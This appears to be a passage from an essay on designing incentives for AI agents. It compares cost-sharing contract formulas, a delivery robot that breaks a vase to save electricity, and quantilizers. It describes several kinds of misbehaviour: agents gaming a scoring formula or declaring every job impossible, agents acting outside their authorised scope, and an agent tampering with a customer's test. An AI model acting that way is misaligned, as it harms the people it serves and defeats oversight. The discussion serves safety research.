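Charging the robot for electricity makes this worse. Suppose going round the vase uses an extra 2 cents of power. With a 50 percent share, the robot saves 1 cent by knocking the vase over, and it saves something at any share above zero. A lower share helps only if the objective also rewards leaving the room undamaged. If that reward is worth half a cent, a robot with a 50 percent share still breaks the vase, but one with a 20 percent share goes round it, because breaking it would save only 0.4 cents.

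A human carrier with the same written contract would walk round the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the law and social norms add unwritten terms to the contract, so the carrier expects to pay for any damage or lose future work. They doubt that a general instruction to minimise impact could replace those terms, since breaking the vase may be right if, for instance, the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment. They conjecture that any robust solution will have to let an AI draw on outside sources of norms, as the human carrier does. FPI contracts also depend on law and custom, so copying only their payment formula into an AI leaves out much of what makes them work.

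Agents can also exploit a formula in ways its designers didn't foresee. When Lin and colleagues trained a model to forecast its budget using rewards but no initial examples, it either declared every job impossible or exploited the scoring with answers in an invalid format. In 2026 several AI developers reported that agents had acted outside their authorised scope, which a spending limit alone would not prevent. An Agent Contract at least restricts which tools the agent may use, which a target cost or share ratio cannot do.

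Some researchers want to change how the agent chooses, not just what it earns. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues for agents that do not maximise an objective function. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes confining a system to a domain where people can reliably reason about its possible effects.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a compromise between maximising an objective and imitating people. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's then employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an AI that makes money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with the actions that a trusted source, such as a group of human engineers, would take. It ranks them by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction, say 10 percent. It is therefore at most ten times as likely as the engineers to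 take any given action.

The contract formula could provide the ranking. If engineers tampered with the customer's test in one of every 10,000 repairs, this quantilizer would do so in at most one of every 1,000. An agent that maximised the FPI formula would tamper whenever it expected to escape notice. But the same restriction applies to good ideas, so the quantilizer would use a brilliant repair that occurred to one engineer in 10,000 no more than once in 1,000 jobs.
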